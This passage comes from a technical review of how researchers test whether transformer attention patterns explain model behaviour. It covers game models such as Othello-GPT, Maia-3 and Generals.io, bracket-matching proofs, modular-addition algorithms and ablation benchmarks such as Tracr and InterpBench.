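A broader account treats Othello-GPT as a collection of local rules. For example, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. On this account, attention mainly gathers the moves, and individual MLP neurons apply many of the rules. Researchers tested the neurons by removing them, but did not test the attention patterns. They removed neurons that respond to board patterns making one particular move legal. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of that move by 1.5% on average and changed the others by 0.03%. In the last layer, it raised the probability of that move by 15%, so those neurons suppress the move.

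The researcher who proposed colour-copying also proposed that particular neurons flip particular tiles. The neurons' weights looked consistent with this theory, and the two cases examined in detail fitted it. The test kept only the neurons whose rules applied to the current move and replaced the others with their averages. This reproduced the model's flips no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept. The researcher acknowledges that a bug could explain the result. Still, the theory had about as much observational support as most of the labels given to Othello heads.

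### Heads in chess and Generals.io

Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, classified the attention heads of a chess model that reads a game as text, unlike Leela. Each move takes two tokens, one for the departure square and one for the arrival square. They averaged each of the 144 heads' patterns over the first 20 tokens of 1,000 games and described eight types. The most common type, "big checkers", has 20 heads, which attend to one player's complete moves. Seven "columns" heads always attend to departure squares or always to arrival squares. Seven "window pane" heads attend to one player's arrival squares when the next token is that player's arrival square, and otherwise attend almost evenly to all tokens. With three plain "checkers" heads, the four most common types account for 37 heads.

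These shapes match the notation, in which the square changes with every token and the player changes every two tokens. A head that responded only to token position could produce most of them. Averaging over games favours such shapes because it obscures anything that depends on the particular game. Three heads in the last layer had diffuse averages, and Davis and Sukthankar concluded that these heads probably depend strongly on the state of the game. They may, but a head that spreads its weight evenly in every game would have the same average. Comparing individual games with the average would distinguish the two cases.

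Davis and Sukthankar did not run any ablations. They link the patterns to move choice because the heads with structured patterns are mostly in the first seven layers, which also contribute most to the choice of move. This is weak evidence, since it applies equally to everything else in those layers. They did compute the average patterns needed for a substitution test, so running one would have been a fairly small step.

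A more specific claim comes from Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In Generals.io, two players expand armies across a grid that is mostly hidden from them, and the winner is the first to capture the other's base, called the general. The network divides the map into patches of 3×3 cells. Most of its heads had no clear interpretation, but one seemed to follow the likely location of the enemy general. Straka and colleagues checked where this head's attention peaked in 2,048 games:

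| Stage of the game | Peak on the general's patch | Peak within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle stage is the most interesting. Once a player has spotted the general, the network receives its location as an input, so it can reach 94% without inferring the location. Before contact, the attention peak is within one patch of the general about twice as often as a random guess would be, but still only 23% of the time.

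Luck does not plausibly explain this head's 32% over so many games, even though it ranked first of 56 by how much attention it gave the general's patch. Picking the best of many heads calls for caution because if 56 unrelated heads each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The head's label is less certain because generals start at least 17 steps apart and first contact reveals the enemy's direction, which makes a uniform guess very easy to beat. A head that tracked the centre of enemy territory might also attend near the general much of the time. Comparing the head with that simpler guess would test the label, and flattening its attention pattern would test whether the network uses the pattern. Straka and colleagues state that their results do not establish a causal role.

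### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had argued over the same problem some years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to highlighting the words with the largest attention weights and presenting them as the reason for a model's answer. None of their models was a transformer. In the main one, an LSTM (a network that processes words in order, here in both directions) produced a vector h_t for each word. A single attention layer summed these vectors, weighted by the attention weights α_t, to give Σ_t α_t h_t, and a final layer turned this sum into a prediction.

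They ran three tests. The first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to the word, and how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation with sensitivity was only about 0.37, but it rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. This suggests that the LSTM was partly responsible for the low correlation. It mixes information from the whole text into every hidden state h_t, so the weight at a word's position does not apply to that word alone.

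Next, they randomly shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text and kept everything else the same. The prediction often hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had attended mainly to "waste", but the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction.

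Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the search for alternative weights. With only two possible answers, the prediction depends on a single number, Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t is the score that the final layer gives to h_t. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens. Keeping the prediction fixed and making the weights sum to one imposes only two constraints on 179 weights, so very different weights can give the same result. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, so they had not shown that any one model would produce all these alternative weights. They acknowledged that the weights might be unlikely under their model.

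Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while attending differently. They succeeded, though they could not move the attention patterns as far from the original's as in the text-by-text search. They also trained models with all attention weights equal. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960. For detecting diabetes in hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news data from the rest of the study because a task that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

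In their most original test, they gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this model too. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
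| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival LSTM model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned for itself, and the rival's weights were much worse except on anaemia. The original attention had clearly picked out useful words. But this result is closer to a successful probe than to an ablation, because it shows that the weights contain information without showing how far the LSTM model relied on them.

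Jain and Wallace's shuffling is the most relevant test for game models because it changes the attention pattern inside the trained model and, unlike the search, does not select for weights that preserve the answer. Where the prediction stayed the same after shuffling, the model did not need that particular pattern for that text. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weight models had all of training to adapt, so they instead test whether a model can learn the task without selective attention.

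The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained rival models for classification, but its method failed to produce different attention patterns for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that when the original model had also learned to fill in missing words, rival models usually had to depart further from its predictions to attend differently. Othello-GPT has to spread probability correctly over 60 possible moves, which constrains its attention patterns more than a yes-or-no answer would. But it also has 64 heads that can compensate for each other, whereas the LSTM models had one attention layer.

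### What observation is good for

Kadem and Zheng regard attention pictures as a source of hypotheses and intervention as the way to test them. In game models, a good picture narrows 360 heads to a handful worth ablating, and few people would think to look for a head that follows knight moves without having seen one. A picture can also suggest which inputs to test, such as Othello games with a pass for the striped heads.

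Observation can also show that a head takes nothing directly from a position, since a weight of zero cancels whatever the value vector holds. Large weights are harder to interpret. Multiplying them by the value vectors, as He and colleagues did, shows what a head contributes without the side effects of an ablation, but not whether later layers depend on that contribution. The same limit applies to the whole causal graphs that researchers have read from Othello-GPT's attention, where an arrow is a prediction about the effect of removing the head.

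## Proofs and small models in which different patterns do the same job

For a few simple tasks, researchers can work out which attention patterns would allow a model to solve the task, not just describe the patterns in one trained model. These patterns vary so widely that researchers cannot identify a model's algorithm from its attention pattern alone.

### Matching brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. For example, "[()]" is balanced but "([)]" is not. The balanced strings with k types of bracket make up a Dyck language. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and the bounded language Dyck(k, D) contains only the strings whose depth never exceeds D. A model trained on these strings predicts the next bracket. The only legal closing bracket at any point is the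 one that matches the last bracket still open, if any.

The obvious attention pattern puts its weight on that last open bracket, and earlier work had found such "stack-like" patterns in some trained models. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether the task requires them. They analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer reduces each position to the type and depth of its bracket. Let e_open and e_close be the first layer's outputs for a matching pair, and let e_last and e′_last be its outputs for any two closing brackets that could come last in the input. Perfect prediction at every length requires

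(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_last − e′_last) = 0

where W_Q and W_K are the second layer's query and key matrices. An opening bracket may get a higher or lower attention score than its partner, but the gap between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. Their proof borrows its idea from the pumping lemma, a standard tool in the theory of formal languages:

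1. Take an input that ends in a closing bracket and insert β copies of a matched pair earlier on. The correct prediction stays the same, because matched brackets do not affect what may follow.
2. Each copy adds the same vector u to the second layer's weighted sum, which becomes v + βu, where v comes from the rest of the input.
3. The network then rescales this sum to a fixed length. If u is not zero, βu swamps v as β grows, and the information about the last open bracket disappears.
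4. A perfect model needs that information, so u must be zero. The weighted value vectors of a matched pair must cancel.

If they cancel, the lengths of the two value vectors fix the ratio of the two attention weights, so the ratio cannot depend on which bracket comes last. (This assumes that no value vector is zero after normalisation.)

Suppose the input is "([]" after a start token. Let the value vector be b₁ for the round bracket, b₂ for the opening square bracket, −b₂ for the closing one and zero for the start token. With equal weights of 1/4, the head's output is b₁/4. Rescaling removes the factor of 1/4, and the MLP can read off that a round bracket is open. If the head instead gives the opening square bracket three times the weight of the closing one, changing the closing bracket's value vector to −3b₂ makes the pair cancel again, so this different attention pattern produces an output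 in the same direction.

Equal weights always satisfy the balance condition, since every gap between scores is zero. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model without positional information can generate bounded Dyck strings of any length using equal attention in both layers. These attention patterns don't reflect the structure of the task, but the first layer still finds the nesting depth. It averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, then compares the result with the start token's share of the average.

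A model may still need a pattern that the task does not require. In the example with weights of 3 to 1, flattening the pattern would leave b₂ − 3b₂ = −2b₂ for every matched pair, and the predictions would be wrong.

The theorem also makes some generous assumptions. The proof that balance is enough uses a six-layer MLP and normalises the attention output before adding the residual stream. In the standard GPT layout, which normalises after the addition, a similar condition is necessary but no longer enough for strings of unlimited length. Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for training strings of length N, in which a matched pair's leftover contribution must shrink in proportion to 1/N. That version applies only when the loss is extremely small. With two types of bracket and even odds of opening or closing, the permitted loss falls sixteenfold with every extra token, so the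 loss of ordinary trained models is probably too high.

### The patterns that training produces

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most 4 deep. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. To compare these patterns, the researchers gave the same input to 40 models with different random starting weights and added up the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

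Despite these figures, each model may have a tidy pattern that differs from the others, since two sharp patterns that focus on different positions differ more than two diffuse random ones. On incomplete strings, the average difference reached 14.51 because some models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start. The variation also depends on the model's design. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to type and depth, the average difference on complete strings fell to 0.24. The theorem allows many patterns in such a model, but the trained models had similar ones.

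Models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues then added a training penalty for predictions that changed when matched brackets were put in front of the input. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. On incomplete strings, the violations no longer predicted accuracy, though the penalty still helped. The measure of violation combines attention weights with value vectors, so it can't be calculated from the attention weights alone.

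A clear attention pattern can also be unrelated to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to repeat its input, and it did so with over 96% accuracy. One layer attended to closing brackets, and another never attended to one type of bracket. Repeating a token requires no information from other positions, because the residual stream already carries that token. The heads might still add a constant that later layers rely on, but their patterns do not explain how the model copies its input.

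Some differences between models may be only differences in labelling. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), bracket models trained from independent starting weights differed both in their interior weights and in how they labelled features at their inputs and outputs. Giving all the models the same frozen input and output weights made those labels the same, so only the interior could vary.

### The clock and the pizza

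Modular addition is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers a and b on a clock with p = 59 positions. They found two algorithms, both of which start by placing each number on a circle:

a → (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p for some whole number k

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles using trigonometric identities such as

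cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

This means multiplying one input by the other. Attention can do that because it computes both weights and value vectors from the input, then multiplies them together.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. The line's angle is t = w(a+b)/2, half the angle of the answer. The network can double this angle with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which needs only absolute values, and ordinary MLP neurons can compute those.

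The algorithms give each candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos w(a+b−c)

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The table shows four pairs that all add up to 4.

| Inputs | Clock: point for the sum | Pizza: midpoint | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0.43, 0.75) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 7 + 9 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−0.43, −0.75) | 1 | 0.87 |
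| 0 + 4 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.43) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails on 5 + 11 because the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Trained networks avoid this by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza model to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A clock model with three circles still got every answer right.

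### How attention affects the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues controlled the role of attention with a number α between 0 and 1. If M is a head's usual attention pattern and J is a table of ones, the model uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

At α = 0, both numbers always get the same weight, so attention can't multiply. One model trained with this setting learned the pizza algorithm, while one with ordinary attention (α = 1) learned the clock. One-layer models switched sharply from pizza to clock as α increased. Wider models switched at a higher α, probably because widening a network adds more capacity to its linear layers than to its attention.

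Both kinds of model can be perfectly accurate, so Zhong and colleagues distinguished them with two measures based on the formulas. The first compares how a small change to each input vector affects the outputs. The two effects should be the same in a model that takes a midpoint, because a midpoint treats the inputs alike. Their similarity was 99.37% in the equal-attention model and 33.36% in the ordinary one. The pizza score for the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs, so the second measure divides the variation in that score among pairs with the same distance by the variation among all pairs. The result was 0.17 in the equal-attention model and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

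They also isolated single circles in the equal-attention model and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance, and the clock formula about 75%. An explanation can therefore fit three quarters of a model's behaviour and still describe the wrong algorithm. The same may be true of proposed circuits, which often leave a similar share of a behaviour unexplained.

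Most models fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of the models with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, grouped all the neurons involved in each learned representation and compared the resulting shapes across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that models with equal attention and models with learned attention use the same algorithm, with geometrically equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reanalysed the original pizza model and reached a similar conclusion. In both kinds of model, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every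 fourth number, and groups with different intervals together single out one answer.

This disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. The formulas predict different scores, and the models' scores differed as predicted, but the models could still share a strategy at a higher level of description. On either view, a model can learn to do modular addition perfectly without selective attention.

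### From possible models to a particular one

The Dyck theorem and the pizza models show that a model can solve a task without attention patterns that reflect the task's structure, but not that a particular trained model would still work if its own pattern were removed. Zhong and colleagues set α before training, so the rest of each network could adapt. Setting α to 0 in a clock model after training would probably do serious damage, because the later layers were trained to receive the product of the inputs.

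Inspecting another single part of the network doesn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, deleting individual weights from a large random transformer in two different ways can approximate two entirely different models, even when the two pruned networks must share any one chosen weight matrix.

Even one fixed network can have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found experimentally that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Intervention therefore doesn't guarantee a unique account of how a model works. But it can answer narrower questions, such as whether overwriting a given pattern changes the model's answers, if the ablation method is reliable.

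### Testing ablations on models with known mechanisms

Researchers can check an ablation method by using it on a model whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. RASP's operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A "select" operation specifies which positions to read from and becomes an attention pattern. An "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions, and operations on single positions become MLPs.

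Two of their programs differ in how much a head depends on its attention pattern. The first calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP marks each x with a 1, and a head averages the marks with equal weights. The model needs this head, but flattening its pattern over the same tokens would change nothing. The second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. It finds each number's place by counting the smaller numbers, and a second head then copies the right number into each place. Flattening that head's pattern would put a blend of all the numbers in every place.

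Compiled models are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to compress them, but compression changed the mechanism. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the compiled model. It seemed to store each number's place as a single quantity, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible place.

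Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The training penalises three things:

- wrong answers;
- different results when the same swap of activations is made in the compiled model and in the matching part of the new model;
- any change in the answer when activations outside the circuit are swapped.

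Gupta and colleagues then replaced each head and MLP in their 16 main models and measured how often the output changed. The table is based on the ranges they report. A method counts as successful on a task if every component in the circuit had a larger effect than every component outside it.

| Replacement | Successful tasks | Largest effect outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 15 of 16 | 0.09 |
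| Mean | 15 of 16 | 0.09 |
| Zero | 12 of 16 | 1.00 |

Zero ablation made components outside the circuit look important in one model and components inside the circuit look unimportant in another. In a model that compares the frequencies of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. In a spam detector, zeroing the circuit's components changed none of the outputs, although resampling them changed every output.

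Resampling had an advantage because the training used swaps between inputs. The mean ablation results are better evidence because the training did not use means. Some of the apparent errors of zero ablation may be real effects, because the training allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

Testing whether the circuit is sufficient was harder. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages at once, only 7 of the 14 classification models kept at least 90% accuracy. One model that outputs a fraction fell to 0%, with answers within 0.05 counted as correct. Replacing any one outside component had little effect, but replacing them all pushed the network into an unusual state, so a true circuit can fail a sufficiency test. For later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of outside components during training,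 to discourage them from backing each other up.

Researchers can also use the benchmark to rank automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was better at finding the true connections than Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. *MIB* (2025) combines InterpBench with tests on ordinary language models. It compares counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, with random circuits as a control. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more tasks to InterpBench but notes that there is still no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

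InterpBench's training fixes which heads belong to the circuit, but not whether a head does its job through its attention pattern, its value vectors or both. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a model depends on a head, but not whether it depends on the head's pattern. Tracr specifies the patterns, so it is the better test for masking and flattening, though Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as only a minimum requirement.

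## Removing whole heads

Deleting a head is the most direct way to test whether a model needs it. Researchers first did this at scale in language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English-to-French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the part that reads the English sentence made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved. Removing many heads together did more harm. Starting with the heads that seemed least important, they could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, before performance dropped sharply.

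A few layers also needed several heads. In the last layer that passes information from the English sentence to the French one, keeping only the best head lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 13 points from the intact model's 36.05.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 heads that read the source sentence in an English-to-Russian model, which lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15 points. The heads that remained longest had recognisable patterns, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. But Voita and colleagues kept training this part of the model as they pruned it, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. Their result shows that ten heads are enough for the task, but the original model may have relied on more. In a synthetic task with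 a known number of hidden features, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports that about one head per feature was enough.

### Causal graphs over Othello moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, used attention patterns to decide which heads to remove from Othello-GPT. They worked with the version Li and colleagues had trained on about 132,000 games played by people trying to win.

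Some Othello moves make later ones possible. In an example from Rohekar and colleagues, Black's first move turns a disc black, which allows Black's next move. White's reply in between doesn't depend on Black's first move, so a causal graph of this opening has an arrow from move 1 to move 3 but none from move 1 to move 2. The team tried to recover such graphs from the eight heads in the last layer, with a separate graph for each head in each game.

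They started from a linear causal model, in which each move i has a value

x_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j + u_i

Here j runs over the earlier moves, G_ij is the direct effect of move j on move i, and u_i is independent noise. Solving for all moves at once gives x = (I − G)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ contains the total effect of each move on every later one, along all paths. A head's result, AV, has the same form, so Rohekar and colleagues treated the value vectors as the noise and the attention pattern as the matrix of total effects. The method then takes four steps:

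1. Divide each row of A by its diagonal entry, the weight that a position gives to itself. With D as the matrix of those diagonal entries, calculate the covariance C = (D⁻¹A)(D⁻¹A)ᵀ and convert it to correlations.
2. Draw a link between every pair of moves.
3. For each pair, test whether the two moves are still correlated when other moves are held fixed. If the p-value is 0.01 or higher for some choice of other moves, treat the pair as independent and delete the link.
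4. Work out the direction of the remaining links, given that a later move cannot cause an earlier one and that some links may come from a hidden common cause.

For equal attention over three moves, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Dividing each row by its diagonal entry gives a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. The matching G has an effect of 1 from move 1 to move 2 and from move 2 to move 3, but no direct effect from move 1 to move 3, even though a third of the attention at move 3 goes to move 1. Moves 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.58, which disappears when move 2 is held fixed. Equal attention is the least selective pattern, but it still corresponds to a definite causal graph, the chain from move 1 to move 2 to move 3, so finding a graph doesn't show that a head attends selectively.

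### Confidence scores and legal moves

To measure how clearly a pattern encodes a graph, Rohekar and colleagues divided the p-values into those that indicated independence and those that indicated dependence. They calculated the entropy of each group, a measure of how spread out its values are, and took the difference:

R = H_ind − H_dep

If two moves are independent, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so H_ind should be high. If they are dependent, the p-values should bunch near zero, so H_dep should be low. A high R therefore means the tests cleanly separated dependent moves from independent ones.

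In 1,000 games of random legal moves, which differ from the purposeful games the model had learned from, its next move was legal about 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves. Its move was more likely to be legal when the average confidence of its last-layer heads was higher, and the same was true of a chess model.

For Othello, they also checked how much of this depended on the causal tests. They compared confidence before legal and illegal predictions at six game lengths between 15 and 30 moves:

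| Tests used to calculate confidence | Lengths with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Pairwise correlations only | 20 |
| One other move held fixed | 17 |
| Both of the above | 17, 20 |
| All tests needed for the graph | 15, 17, 20, 22 |

The version based on raw attention values (first row) separated legal from illegal predictions at only one of the six lengths tested, which could easily be luck. The full set of tests did better, so the relations between rows of the pattern contain information about the model's errors that individual weights don't. But this is a correlation, and a confusing game could disrupt both the attention pattern and the prediction.

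### What removing the Othello heads shows

Rohekar and colleagues ran a pruning experiment to seek causal evidence. They gave a confidence score to each of the eight last-layer heads in each of the 1,000 games and ranked all 8,000 scores together. They removed the heads with the lowest 10% of scores, then the lowest 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how often the model still chose a legal move. Then they repeated this starting with the highest scores. Accuracy stayed higher when they removed the low-confidence heads first.

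The model therefore depends on at least some of its last-layer heads, and the score is related to which ones. But the experiment had no baseline that removed heads at random, so the gap could mean that confident heads are unusually useful, that unconfident heads contribute unusually little, or that unconfident heads harm performance.

Ranking heads from all the games together also creates a bias, because one game can lose all eight heads while another loses none. The model makes more mistakes in games with low scores, so removing low-scoring heads first concentrates the cuts on games it was more likely to get wrong anyway, while removing high-scoring heads first concentrates them on games it was more likely to get right. This would produce a gap between the two orders even if all eight heads mattered equally within every game. It can't explain a very large gap, since the intact model chose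 an illegal move only 12% of the time after 15 moves. Removing the same number of heads from every game would have avoided the problem.

It is also unclear what the confidence score measures. Dividing the rows by their diagonal entries has no effect on the correlations, because correlations don't depend on scale. If a_i is row i of the attention pattern, the correlation between moves i and j is simply the cosine similarity of their rows:

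corr(i, j) = a_i · a_j / (‖a_i‖ ‖a_j‖)

Two moves count as related if the head attends to similar positions from both. The calculation doesn't use the value vectors, so a head could have a high score even if it retrieves no useful information.

Most rows of a last-layer pattern can't affect the prediction either. No later layer moves information between positions, so only the last row can influence the next move. After 20 moves, 171 of the 190 pairs of moves are outside that row. Confidence may therefore mostly reflect how orderly the information from earlier layers is, rather than how the head produces the next move.

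The experiment also left the other 56 heads in place, including any early ones that follow a single player's moves. By the last layer, the model may already have most of the board information it needs, as Hazineh and colleagues suspected of their own Othello model.

### A knight-fork head in Maia-3

Maia-3 is a family of chess networks that predict which move a human of a given skill level would play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built them with one position for each square, as in Leela. Each head's pattern has two ingredients:

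A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + B)

The usual dot products compare the contents of the squares. B is a geometric bias calculated from a compressed summary of the whole board, and it can, for example, direct attention to squares a particular piece could reach.

In a series of blog posts in 2026, the independent researcher David Litman looked for the part of Maia-3 that detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. To keep the cases simple, Litman used only forks in which the knight attacked the king and queen, captured nothing and was safe from immediate capture. The network was the smallest Maia-3, with 5 million parameters and eight layers numbered from 0 to 7, and was set to imitate a very strong player.

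To find where the fork emerges, Litman applied the network's final output step to the residual stream after each layer. This gives the logit (the score before softmax converts it to a probability) that each move would have if the network stopped there. The logit first crossed a chosen threshold straight after the attention heads of layer 5 for 92% of forks, compared with 18% for the second-best move. Head 5 in that layer also had a suggestive pattern. In one example position, 23.8% of the attention from the knight's square went to the square where the knight would land, about 15 times an equal share. The head's geometric bias also closely resembled the pattern of squares a knight can reach.

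Litman then subtracted head 5's output from the residual stream and ran the rest of the network as usual. Over 100 positions, the fork's logit fell by an average of 2.94, or 2.78 in a later account of the experiment. A drop of 2.78 makes the fork about 16 times less likely relative to a move whose logit stays the same. Removing any other head in the layer changed the fork's logit by at most 0.14. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head in the layer. These comparisons show that the large drop isn't a general effect of removing a head at this depth.

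### Forks or knight moves

Litman pointed out a confound in calling this head a "fork detector", the obvious label. Every fork in the sample was a knight move, and the head's geometric bias had the shape of a knight move, so removing the head might make the model worse at knight moves in general. Comparing this head with others cannot settle the question because all the heads were tested on the same positions, so the control has to vary the moves.

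Early checks suggested that the head mattered for other kinds of strong knight moves but not for pawn forks. Follow-up experiments confirmed the pawn result on 250 positions in which a pawn forked the king and queen. Removing head 5 changed the pawn move's logit by only +0.10, so the head can't be a general fork detector.

The follow-up then sorted non-fork knight moves by how highly the network rated them and whether they created a real threat. The table gives the change in a move's logit when the head is removed, so a negative number means the head normally raises that logit.

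| Knight move | No new attack | Creates a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| The network's top choice | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| A move the network rejects | +0.78 | +0.27 |

The head raises the logits of good knight moves, especially those that create threats, and lowers the logits of pointless ones. When a knight attacked a piece without creating a real threat, the head lowered the move's logit more if the piece was more valuable. Removing the head raised the logit by 0.56 for such attacks on a queen, 0.13 for a rook, and close to zero for a bishop. "Knight move auditor" replaced "fork detector" as the head's label, since the head evaluates knight moves by the threats they create.

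The new label fits far more of the evidence, but the table's result comes partly from how the moves were sorted. The table counts a move as good or bad according to whether the network itself ranks it high or low. A move tends to rank high because heads raise its score, so this sorting will make almost any influential head appear to raise the scores of good moves and lower those of bad ones. Ratings from a separate chess engine would avoid the problem. The pawn fork evidence doesn't have this weakness, and it is enough to rule out the original label.

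Every test removed the head's whole output, so these results do not show that the knight-shaped pattern itself matters. Litman acknowledges that the experiment did not test the two components of the head's attention separately. Elsewhere in the network, a bias pattern that looked just like bishop moves had no relation to where bishop moves became readable, so a pattern's shape alone is a poor guide to whether the network uses it.

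### The same network at different skill levels

Whether a network needs a head can also depend on the test conditions. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 heads in a larger Maia-3 network at 19 skill settings, from an Elo rating of 700 (a weak player) to 2500 (a very strong one). The skill level is an input, so the weights stay the same.

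One head in layer 2 contributed between 0.5 and 0.75 logits to forks at every skill setting. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest, and accounted for 30% of the total effect on knight forks at the highest. An experimenter who tested only weak play could have dismissed the two deeper heads.

Litman summarised the shift with an average depth, weighted by the size of each head's effect:

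average depth = Σ_l l · m_l / Σ_l m_l

Here m_l is the total absolute change in the move's logit from removing each head in layer l in turn. For knight forks, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper between the lowest and highest skill settings. It also moved 0.29 layers deeper for the best alternative move in the same positions and 0.32 for blunders, even though both became less likely as skill rose. About a third of the shift therefore seems to be a general effect of the skill setting, and the rest is specific to the fork or to something correlated with it. Because the measure uses absolute changes, it counts a head that suppresses a move the same as one that supports it.

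### Sudoku heads and local damage

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) tested heads by removing them and looking at where on the board the damage appeared. The model was an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, with each digit placement as one token. It filled 98.4% of cells correctly in new puzzles. In the middle layers, many heads concentrated their attention on particular rows, columns or 3×3 boxes.

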